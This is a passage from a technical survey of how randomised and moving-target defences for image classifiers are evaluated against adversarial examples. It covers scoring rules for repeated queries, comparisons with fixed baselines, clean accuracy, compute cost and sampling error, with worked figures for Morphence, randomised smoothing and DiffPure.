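Shared gradients remain a plausible explanation, but these numbers aren't enough to confirm it. Ahmed and colleagues suggest training the networks in a pool to have different gradients. That would stop one network's gradient from helping an attack on another, but it wouldn't guarantee robustness, as ARC's success against the DVERGE networks shows.

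## How repeated tries and random answers are counted

A fixed classifier always gives the same answer for the same image, so an evaluator can mark each test image right or wrong after one query. A defence that draws a new model or new noise for each query may label an image correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Each image therefore has a probability of being labelled correctly, and the evaluator must combine these probabilities into a single accuracy figure. There are several ways to do this, and they can rank the same two defences in opposite orders.

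### Three scores

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the defence labels image $x$ correctly on one query. The image may be clean or adversarial, and it stays the same across queries.

- Accuracy on one draw is the average of $p(x)$ over the test images.
- Accuracy of the combined answer is the share of images that the defence labels correctly after it averages many draws or takes a majority vote among them.
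- Survival over $N$ tries is the chance that the defence answers correctly on all of them, averaged over the images.

With two classes, a large enough vote is right whenever $p(x)$ is above one half. With more classes, the correct label only has to be the most common one. Averaging the network's scores can give a different result from a vote. If the correct class leads by 1 on two draws and trails by 4 on a third, it wins the vote but has the lower average score.

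The evaluations in earlier sections don't all use the same score. Sengupta and colleagues scored MTDeep on one draw, and Dbouk and Shanbhag did the same with their random mixtures. Song and colleagues' fMTD takes a vote. In Ares, the attacker wins at the first wrong answer in up to 20 rounds. This is close to the third score, except that the image changes each round.

### Surviving N tries

If every query gets a fresh and independent draw, the chance of two correct answers in a row is $p(x)\times p(x)$, and the chance of $N$ in a row is $p(x)^N$. For $M$ test images, the third score is therefore

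$$S_N=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}p(x_i)^N .$$

The evaluator has to raise each image's probability to the power $N$ before averaging. Averaging first hides the difference between a defence that is slightly unreliable on every image and one that is completely unreliable on a few. The table compares three made-up defences that all score 90% on one draw. Figures are percentages.

| Behaviour of the defence | One draw | Vote over many draws | Right on all 10 tries | Right on all 20 tries |
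|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right with probability 0.9 on every image | 90 | 100 | 35 | 12 |
| Always right on 90% of images, always wrong on 10% | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Always right on half the images, right with probability 0.8 on the rest | 90 | 100 | 55 | 51 |

With voting, the first and third defences are right on every image, but the first is the worst of the three if an attacker can keep trying. The theorists have already described the first defence. When any perturbation fools at most one of ten classifiers, choosing among them at random is right 90% of the time on every image. The theorists' gains from random choice are for a single draw. The coin toss between two classifiers does worse, with accuracy falling from 50% on one try to 25% after two and 0.1% after ten.

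As $N$ grows, survival falls towards the share of images that the defence never gets wrong. A small error rate only delays this. An attacker is more likely than not to have succeeded at least once after 7 tries if $p(x)$ is 0.9, after 69 if it is 0.99 and after 693 if it is 0.999.

### Repeated queries against randomised smoothing

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues measured this effect on randomised smoothing in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). Randomised smoothing adds random noise to $n$ copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Its designers used $n=100$. For comparison, Lucas and colleagues built a version that resets the random number generator before every prediction, so it always adds the same $n$ noise patterns.

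In one evaluation, the model classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image. The answers were shuffled and divided into groups of $n$, and the most common label in each group counted as one prediction by the randomised defence. The share of correct predictions for an image was $p$, and $p^N$ was the chance that the defence would classify it correctly on all $N$ tries. The version with fixed noise needed only one prediction per image, because its answer for a given image never changes.

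The accuracy of the randomised version fell as the number of tries grew, while that of the fixed version stayed level. The randomised version did worse at every value of $n$ tested, including 100. The paper describes no adversarial change to the images, so repetition alone seems to have caused the extra errors. The experiment may understate the decline over very many tries. At $n=100$, each image gets only 1,000 predictions, so an image that the defence gets wrong once in 5,000 predictions would usually appear safe.

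Voting over more copies slows the decline. Suppose there are two classes and the classifier is right on 60% of the noisy copies of an image. With one copy per try, it would almost never be right on all of 20 tries. A vote over 101 copies is right about 98% of the time, so it would have about a 67% chance of being right on all of 20 tries and about a 13% chance on all of 100. Most images are further from an even split than this and would stay correctly classified for many more tries.

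Lucas and colleagues argue that a randomised classifier can never beat its fixed version against an attacker who repeats the same input, which is true on average but not for every image. If an evaluator chooses the fixed noise at random, the fixed version has the same chance $p$ of being right on an image as the randomised version. But an unlucky choice makes the fixed version wrong on that image every time, whereas the randomised version would sometimes be right. *ADS-C* (2026), which is about stopping rivals from using a classifier's answers to copy it, accepts the same kind of persistent error so that repeated queries reveal nothing new.

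Fixing the noise also removes randomised smoothing's mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the label. The guarantee depends on fresh random noise, and an attacker who knows the fixed noise patterns can design a change for those patterns alone.

### Which attackers can keep trying

Lucas and colleagues call this threat the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking their parents for something until they get it. The attacker needs only the label, not gradients or scores, and doesn't have to improve the image between tries. The researchers consider the threat realistic where queries require few resources and carry little risk, and one success is worth a lot. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter would fit this description.

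A physical attack can also get many draws. In fMTD, each car makes its own set of models, so a sticker on a road sign is tried against a different set in every passing car. Each car is another chance for an attacker who needs only one of them to misread the sign. If the attacker wants to mislead a particular car, there may be only one try, and accuracy on one draw (or one vote) is then the better measure.

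Randomness hinders attackers who need an example to work repeatedly. If an example fools the defence half the time, it has only a 3% chance of working five times in a row, whereas an example that fools a fixed classifier works every time. Amich and Eshete have this kind of attacker in mind when they object to fixed models. However, randomness also means that an example that failed once may succeed when the attacker tries it again.

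A strict limit on tries weakens the point made by Lucas and colleagues. If a service locks an account after three failures, an attacker facing $p=0.9$ succeeds 27% of the time, and one facing $p=0.99$ only 3%. But the service has to recognise the failed attempts, and a group of attackers can spread them over many accounts. Amich and Eshete considered refusing to answer suspicious users and decided against it, because a user's queries are seldom a reliable sign of an attack and the service would turn away honest customers.

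To prevent attackers from getting a new random answer by resubmitting the same image, a service could also store its first answer and return it each time. An attacker might still get a new random answer by changing one pixel by a negligible amount, unless the defence uses the same random choices for every image.

Repeating a query within one Morphence pool gains the attacker nothing, because the rule for choosing a student is deterministic. The attacker gets a new draw only when the pool is replaced. For this defence, $N$ is the number of pools the attacker can wait for, and $p(x)$ is the probability that a newly made pool labels the image correctly.

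### When the evaluator counts bad luck as an attack

Most attacks check many versions of an image for a wrong answer. If the evaluator stops at the first wrong answer, a randomised defence can fail because the attack queried it many times. The evaluator has then measured roughly how often the defence answers correctly on all $N$ tries, but may report this as accuracy on a single random draw.

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, raised this objection while testing their own defence. It makes 1,500 small, partly random changes to an incoming image, guided by a network trained to recognise what typical images look like, and then passes the image to an ordinary classifier. If $T(x)$ is the changed image and $f$ gives the classifier's scores, they define the defence as

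$$F(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(T(x))\big],$$

the average score over all possible random changes. This average always gives the same label for the same image, even though each draw varies. Nobody can compute it exactly, so Hill and colleagues estimate it from a finite number of copies. With about 10 copies, the label of many images still changed from one estimate to the next, although the same images were consistently right with about 150.

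Earlier evaluators often used one copy, or the 10 to 30 copies that the attack used for its gradients. Suppose such an estimate is wrong by chance 1% of the time on an image that the full average classifies correctly. Hill and colleagues ran 50 attack steps from each of five starting points, which gives about 250 checks. If the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false success would be $1-0.99^{250}$, or about 92%.

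They therefore checked each attack in two stages. At each step, 15 copies supplied the gradient and a provisional label. If that label was wrong, they classified 150 new copies and counted the attack as successful only if their average was still wrong. Under this rule, the defence had 54.90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 0% for the undefended classifier. Even 150 copies may not be enough for long attacks. In a test with 1,000 steps, they thought some late successes were probably due to chance.

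The classifier in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) can reject an image, and even a clean image would probably be rejected at least once if an evaluator submitted it often enough. The researchers therefore use the same set of noise patterns for every attack in a series on one image, so that the answer can change only if the image does.

Hill and colleagues' rule is fair for a defence that averages many copies, but it overstates the accuracy of one that answers from a single draw. If a defence is right with probability 0.6 on every image, the rule gives it 100%, but its users would get the right answer only 60% of the time. Averaging can also require too much computation to deploy. With 150 copies and 1,500 changes to each, Hill and colleagues' defence makes 225,000 network computations before it classifies an image.

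Averaging doesn't always favour the defence, either. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, saved the finished adversarial images, then scored them using 1 or 50 purified copies of each. They tested two diffusion purifiers and an energy-based defence, the type that Hill and colleagues proposed in 2020. They also rescored images made with *DiffAttack*, an earlier attack on such purifiers. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10.

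| Defence and attack | Clean, 1 copy | Clean, 50 copies | Attacked, 1 copy | Attacked, 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion, *DiffAttack* | 89.00 | 93.33 | 55.49 | 61.57 |
| Continuous diffusion, Du and colleagues' attack | 89.00 | 93.33 | 45.69 | 42.75 |
| Discrete diffusion, *DiffAttack* | 85.68 | 89.80 | 64.70 | 67.65 |
| Discrete diffusion, Du and colleagues' attack | 85.69 | 92.94 | 40.20 | 35.29 |
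| Energy-based, Du and colleagues' attack | 72.16 | 85.69 | 7.84 | 6.08 |

Averaging raised clean accuracy in every case. It also raised accuracy under *DiffAttack* but lowered it under the stronger attack. One would expect this if the stronger attack made the defence usually wrong on more images. With a single draw, the defence still classifies some of those images correctly by chance, but averaging over many draws removes these occasional correct answers. The same effect may explain Kassis and colleagues' lower figure for DiffPure with a ten-copy vote.

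*DiffAttack* originally reported 46.88% accuracy for the continuous diffusion purifier, about 9 points below the rescored figure with one copy and 15 below the figure with 50. Du and colleagues warn that recording the first wrong draw can make an attack look more effective than it is. They also corrected problems in earlier code, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole difference. For the energy-based defence, the choice of score matters far less than the choice of attack, and accuracy is below 8% with either score.

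Stopping at the first wrong draw can also make an attack look too weak, because the image it keeps may not fool the defence a second time. This happened with AutoAttack against random transformations. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* describes a corrected version of AutoAttack that evaluates each candidate 20 times and keeps the one with the lowest accuracy. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* noted in 2025 that there is still no agreed rule for scoring random answers. At a minimum, an evaluator should choose the final image before scoring it on fresh draws, using as many copies per answer as the deployed defence would.

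### Replaying old examples on Morphence's new pools

Amich and Eshete tested whether replacing Morphence's pool stops an attacker from reusing earlier successes. They ran SPSA against the first pool only and then submitted the resulting examples to pools 2 to 5. The rate of failed repeats is $a/b$, where $b$ is the number of examples that fooled the first pool and $a$ is the number of those that failed on a later one. This rate averaged about 87% on MNIST and 21% on CIFAR-10 across the later pools.

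The MNIST figure is probably based on few examples. Morphence labelled 97.77% of MNIST images correctly under SPSA and 99.04% without an attack. If the first pool was tested on 1,000 images, as in the main experiment, it would have mislabelled about 22 under attack, including about 10 that it would have mislabelled anyway. Each example would then change the rate by several points. If the first pool was tested on all 5,000 test images, there would be about five times as many examples. Neither paper gives the number of examples. Amich and colleagues report the same two percentages for Morphence-2.0, even though it chooses its students differently, so they may have carried the results over from the first version.

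The SPSA settings were also weak, and a weak attack may produce examples that barely fool the first pool. Such examples are likely to fail after any small change to the models. If a longer attack had pushed the images further past the decision boundary, more of them might still have worked after the models changed.

Replaying old examples against a new pool shows how long a success lasts, but not how hard it is to find a new one. The old examples contain no information about the new pool, whereas a fresh attack would query it and could find different weaknesses. The new pool may have just as many adversarial examples as the old one, in different places.

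The main tests allow a rough estimate of how much a fresh attack gains over replaying old examples, since SPSA attacked each of the five pools on its own 1,000 images. On CIFAR-10 with $p=9$ adversarially trained students, about 37% of images were misclassified under attack. If 79% of these adversarial images still fool a replacement pool, replaying them would fool it on about 29% of all images, and a fresh attack would again fool it on about 37%. On MNIST, the figures would be about 0.3% for replaying and 2.2% for a fresh attack. An attacker could also start the new search from the old example, which might take fewer queries than starting from the clean image.

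The experiment's choice of examples also favours the later pools. It keeps only examples that fooled the first pool, so that pool's accuracy on them is zero by definition. No later pool can do worse, so any difference from the first pool will look like an improvement.

Suppose 1,000 adversarial images each have a 30% chance of fooling any newly made pool, independently of the others. About 300 fool the first pool. When the evaluator replays those 300 on the second pool, about 210 fail, a failed-repeat rate of 70%. But the second pool is no more robust than the first. About 210 of the 700 images that failed against the first pool would fool the second, but the replay leaves them out. If the evaluator submitted all 1,000 images to both pools, each pool's accuracy would be about 70%.

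An attacker has no reason to give up on an image that fails once. In this example, an attacker who submits every image to each of five pools in turn would succeed at least once on $1-0.7^5$, or about 83%, of the images. If the service had kept the first pool, the same attacker would have succeeded on 30%.

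## Which comparison shows what the movement adds

Unlike its undefended baseline, Morphence uses several models, adversarial training, a rule for choosing an answer and replacement of the model pool. The second version also adds a detector. A gain over the baseline could come from any of these, so it can't show whether the movement helped.

Comparing the defence with something closer to it narrows down where the gain comes from.

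| Comparator | What a difference from it measures |
|---|---|
| Undefended model | The whole package |
| One adversarially trained model | Everything except adversarial training: several models, the rule for choosing an answer, any detector, and movement |
| The same pool, voting as a fixed ensemble | The rule for choosing an answer |
| The same pool without renewal | Replacement over time |
| The deterministic version | Unpredictability from one query to the next |

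Each comparator needs an attack designed for it, or the difference will also measure how well each attack suits its target. The last two rows are the same for Morphence, because each of its pools is deterministic until it expires. For a defence that draws one model per query, permanently fixing the draw leaves only one model from the pool.

Amich and Eshete report only the first two comparisons and did not test the majority vote they had rejected. A vote can be hard to beat. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) reports that a majority vote among three adversarially trained models reached 57.32% accuracy under attack. It also reports that voting can beat each member used alone if the members' losses respond differently enough to changes in the image. A pool of models could therefore do better than one model without any movement.

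### Splitting Morphence's gain

The table breaks down Morphence's gains on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, with nine of the ten students adversarially trained ($p=9$). The first column of figures is Morphence's gain over the undefended model, the second is the gain of one adversarially trained model, and the third is the difference. The PGD row comes from the second paper, by Amich and colleagues.

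| Attack | Morphence | One adversarially trained model | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 18.80 | 16.64 | 2.16 |
| SPSA | 23.87 | 20.12 | 3.75 |
| PGD | 0.15 | 4.34 | −4.19 |
| C&W | 39.66 | 0.09 | 39.57 |
| FGSM, made on a copy | 23.86 | 22.31 | 1.55 |
| C&W, made on a copy | 3.67 | 3.36 | 0.31 |

A single adversarially trained model achieves 89% of Morphence's gain under FGSM and 84% under SPSA. With $p=8$, Morphence does slightly worse than the single model under FGSM (a difference of −0.18).

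Morphence's 39.57-point lead over the adversarially trained model under C&W probably comes mostly from a difference in how the two were attacked. Morphence faced transferred examples, while the adversarially trained model almost certainly faced examples made directly against it, since its accuracy fell to 1.34%. When the attacker had to work from a copy in both cases, the lead fell to 0.31 points. The same difference probably inflates the 2.16-point lead under FGSM, which is 1.55 points when both attacks use copies.

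### Why the subtraction is only a guide

Adversarial training could have caused more or less than 16.64 of the 18.80 points, because Morphence's adversarially trained students went through a different process from the single model used for comparison.

The parts can also depend on one another, in which case each part's share changes with the order of subtraction. Amich and Eshete's FGSM results on MNIST show how large this effect can be. The undefended model scores 9.98%, one adversarially trained model 42.38%, a pool with no adversarial training about 18%, and the full defence 71.43%. Adding the pool to the undefended model is worth about 8 points, but adding it after adversarial training is worth 29. (The pool without adversarial training had four students and the full defence had ten, so some of the difference may come from pool size.)

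A fairer test would measure all four combinations, with the same number of students in each pool and an attack made for each system. If the pool helped more with adversarial training than without it, the evaluator could report that joint effect separately.

On average, replacing the pool adds nothing to the accuracy in any of these tests. Amich and Eshete send each finished adversarial image to one pool, and all five pools come from the same procedure, so using the first pool for all 5,000 images would give the same expected accuracy. The same applies to SPSA if, as seems likely, the pool did not change during an attack. Only the separate replay test measured the effect of replacement.

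### Testing a defence beside the model underneath it

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) makes this kind of comparison for nine defences that run an optimisation on every query. Some alter the incoming image, and others alter the network's parameters or internal activations. The paper reports each defence's accuracy under attack beside that of the fixed model it was built on. The table gives six of the nine, on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Accuracies are percentages, and the last column gives the time per query relative to the fixed model.

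| Designers of the defence | Their own figure | Croce and colleagues' test | Fixed model alone | Difference in points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 | −1.7 | 2× |
| Wu and colleagues | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 | −2.0 | 46× |
| Alfarra and colleagues | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 0.0 | 8× |
| Hwang and colleagues | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | −5.5 | 40× |
| Mao and colleagues | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | −1.0 | 407× |
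| Yoon and colleagues | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | +33.7 | 176× |

Compared with an undefended model with 0% accuracy, the defence by Alfarra and colleagues would show a gain of 66.6 points, all of which comes from the fixed model underneath. The first, second, fourth and fifth defences in the table make a robust model slightly worse. Yoon and colleagues' defence does add robustness, because it protects an ordinary network that has none of its own. The three defences left out of the table gained between 3.7 and 5.6 points over fixed models that scored below 8%.

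Even a comparison with the right baseline can mislead if the attack is weak. Kang and colleagues compared their defence with the fixed model and found a gain of about 4 points. In part of their test, they ran AutoAttack on the fixed model and then tried the resulting images on the defence. But AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails, and it fails often on a robust model, so most of those images were clean. Croce and colleagues instead transferred images that raised the loss as far as possible, whether or not they fooled the fixed model. On 1,000 images, this lowered the defence's accuracy from 60.9% to 52.2%, slightly below the fixed model's.

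### Deterministic versions of randomised defences

Croce and colleagues sometimes fixed the seed of a defence's random number generator to see whether the benefit came from the optimisation or the randomness. Lucas and colleagues made this the main comparison for three randomised defences. They ran white-box PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 against each defence and a deterministic version of it that reused the same noise for every prediction.

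For randomised smoothing, the two versions reached the same accuracy once each prediction used about five noisy copies of the image. Lucas and colleagues concluded that the robustness comes from combining several answers near the original image, not from unpredictability. The result fits that conclusion, but a vote over many copies hardly varies between queries, so the test provides little evidence about a defence that answers from a single draw.

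The second is an energy-based defence like Hill and colleagues', which adds noise to an image and then corrects it. Its random and deterministic versions were almost equally robust, whether they used one, two or five parallel runs. The one-run result is more informative because it involves no averaging, which could hide the effect of the randomness.

The diffusion purifier DiffPure gave a different result. Lucas and colleagues attacked it with A-PGD, one of AutoAttack's versions of PGD. They also tested versions of DiffPure that cycled through a few fixed noise patterns.

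| Noise in DiffPure | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| One fixed pattern | 67% |
| Two patterns in turn | 83% |
| Three patterns in turn | 88% |
| Fully random | 88% |

Since 67 is 76% of 88, Lucas and colleagues inferred that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising, which needs no randomness. Alternatively, the attack may have worked poorly against changing noise, inflating the scores of the varying versions.

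Their own figures support the alternative. Suppose an attacker facing two patterns ignores one and attacks only the other. Accuracy on the attacked pattern would be 67%. On the ignored pattern it should be no higher than DiffPure's clean accuracy, which *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* puts at about 89%. If each pattern is equally likely to answer, accuracy is at most

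$$\frac{67+89}{2}=78\%.$$

With three patterns the limit is (67 + 89 + 89)/3, or about 82%. The measured scores were 83% and 88%, so A-PGD did worse than this crude strategy would have. This assumes that the other patterns are as easy to attack as the one tested, and sampling error could explain some of the excess. Still, A-PGD left accuracy at 88% with three known patterns, almost the clean accuracy, which gives little reason to trust the same figure for the fully random version.

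These results are from 2023 and cover one attack, and later evaluations found DiffPure much weaker. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, DiffPure's accuracy was 69.04% under 20 steps of PGD with one draw per step, and 48.93% under 200 steps with 20 draws per step.

The same paper also challenges the 67% figure for fixed noise. Its researchers built two purifiers in DiffPure's framework and gave the attacker the exact random numbers the defence would use. One purifier adds noise only at the start, and it lost almost all its robustness when the attacker knew that noise. The other also adds noise at every denoising step, and it kept a significant part of its robustness until the attacker knew the later noise too. The paper concludes, contrary to Lucas and colleagues, that robustness comes mainly from randomness and that the denoising removes adversarial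 changes poorly.

The results may disagree because Lucas and colleagues' deterministic version was still partly random. They describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component and say they reset the seed for that noise, but DiffPure normally also adds noise during denoising. If that later noise kept changing, the 67% would resemble the result for the second purifier when the attacker knew only the initial noise. A weaker attack could also explain the difference.

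The random version can still be robust even though accuracy is low when the noise is known. An attacker who can't predict the noise has to find one change that works for most draws, which is harder. Some of the accuracy DiffPure keeps under later attacks may be real protection on a single draw, and some may disappear under a better attack.

### Searching for what the attack missed

Lucas and colleagues recommend that designers of randomised defences also publish results for a deterministic version, partly because randomness would disrupt a grid search. In this search, an evaluator tests a fine grid of changes to an image along a few chosen directions, since testing every possible change is infeasible. With $K$ directions and $B$ values along each, there are at most $B^K$ changes to test, so six directions with nine values each give at most 531,441.

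The evaluator then runs PGD along the same directions. If the grid search finds adversarial examples for images where PGD fails, the gradients are probably misleading. Lucas and colleagues ran this test with an L2 budget of 0.5 on an undefended network and on one defended by k-Winners-Take-All, which disrupts its gradients. The table shows the percentage of images known to be vulnerable that each search identified.

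| Network | Grid | PGD, 1 run | PGD, 10 runs | PGD, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 95 | 63 | 86 | 91 |

Ten runs of PGD were enough to find the vulnerable images on the undefended network, but even 20 runs missed some on the defended one. The same search would work on a Morphence pool, since the pool's outputs are consistent while it is in use.

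### Clean accuracy

A defence that gains 2 points under attack may still be worth having if it makes fewer mistakes on clean images. The case for Morphence is stronger on these images. With $p=9$, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 82.65%, about 7 points above the adversarially trained model's 75.37%.

The advantage seems to come from how Morphence chooses a student. Amich and colleagues found that the first version of Morphence sent 91% of clean CIFAR-10 images to ordinarily trained students. A fixed pair of models, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, might perform about as well with the same selection rule. Neither Morphence paper tests such a pair.

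Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack can be combined if the evaluator assumes a share $q$ of adversarial queries. With clean accuracy $c$ and accuracy under attack $r$, overall accuracy is

$$(1-q)\,c+q\,r .$$

For Morphence-2.0 on CIFAR-10, lowering the detector's threshold from the 95th to the 90th percentile raises accuracy under PGD by 23.85 points and lowers clean accuracy by 3.90. The lower threshold gives higher overall accuracy only if more than 14% of queries are PGD examples. By the same calculation, ordinary adversarial training gives higher overall accuracy than an undefended model under FGSM only if more than a third of queries are adversarial. These break-even points assume that all mistakes are equally harmful. If one successful attack does far more damage than one ordinary error, a defence is worthwhile at a much smaller share of adversarial queries.

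### Computing cost

Morphence runs ten networks on every query, so comparing it with one network of the same size gives Morphence ten times as much computation. The same computation could instead run a much larger adversarially trained network, or a vote among ten networks. Training also takes a lot of computation. The main experiment used 50 student models to answer 5,000 queries, one for every 100, and with $p=9$, 45 of the 50 needed adversarial training. Amich and Eshete report no measured times.

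Random choice has the advantage of running only one network per query, so Dbouk and Shanbhag can compare a random mixture of two networks with one adversarially trained network at equal computation. The mixture still takes twice the storage and requires training both networks.

The compute a purifier needs depends on the number of denoising steps. In one test in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, increasing the network evaluations per image from 20 to 100 raised clean accuracy from 81.45% to 85.94%, but accuracy under attack only from 45.21% to 47.27%. *DiffAttack* reports that longer diffusion, which adds more noise, lowers clean accuracy, and that a moderate length gives the best accuracy under attack.

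A defence that takes a lot of computation to run also takes a lot to test. An attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step on 1,024 ImageNet-sized pictures took about seven days on eight graphics cards. That is about 1.3 hours of one card's time per picture, which an attacker with a single valuable target could easily spend. The paper presents the computation as a burden on the attacker, but most of it falls on the evaluator, who needs a thousand pictures for a precise estimate.

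### Sampling error and the choice of settings

A remainder of two points is small enough for chance to matter. The standard error of an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ independent test images is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$, or about 0.7 points for an accuracy near 39% on 5,000 images. The standard error of the difference between two such systems is about 1.0 point if their errors are independent. The FGSM remainder of 2.16 points is just over twice that standard error, and the SPSA remainder of 3.75 points is nearly four times. Testing both systems on the same images would usually make the comparison more precise, but calculating the standard error would then require the number of images that only one of them classifies correctly, which neither Morphence paper gives.

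This calculation treats the models as fixed, although training them again would give different accuracies. Morphence's score averages over five pools, while the comparison model's score comes from one training run. Suppose the true accuracies of pools vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, and those of retrained comparison models do too. The standard error of the difference would become

$$\sqrt{1.0^2+\frac{2^2}{5}+2^2}\approx 2.4\ \text{points},$$

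which is larger than the whole FGSM remainder. Amich and Eshete don't report how much their pools varied. Publishing the five separate accuracies would have given a first estimate.

The choice of settings could also have favoured Morphence. Amich and Eshete tried different values of $p$ and of the noise added to the weights, looked at the accuracy under the same attacks as in the main tests, and kept the values that worked well. On CIFAR-10, for example, they chose a noise scale of 0.05, where accuracy under FGSM was highest. They mention no separate validation images for this search. Their published algorithms also use a set called $X_{test}$ to decide whether a student is accurate enough and when to stop training it, and the same name refers to the 5,000 images in the final evaluation. Taken literally, the test images helped to select both the settings and the students. (The detector in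 Morphence-2.0 is an exception, since Amich and colleagues set its threshold using training images.)

Such selection tends to raise the reported accuracy. If five settings were equally good and each score had an independent error of 0.7 points, the best of the five would look about 0.8 points better than it was. Variation between pools would increase that figure. Reporting both $p=8$ and $p=9$ helps a little, because it shows that the FGSM remainder changes sign between them. It would be cleaner to choose the settings on one set of images, then train new pools and comparison models and evaluate them on a second set.
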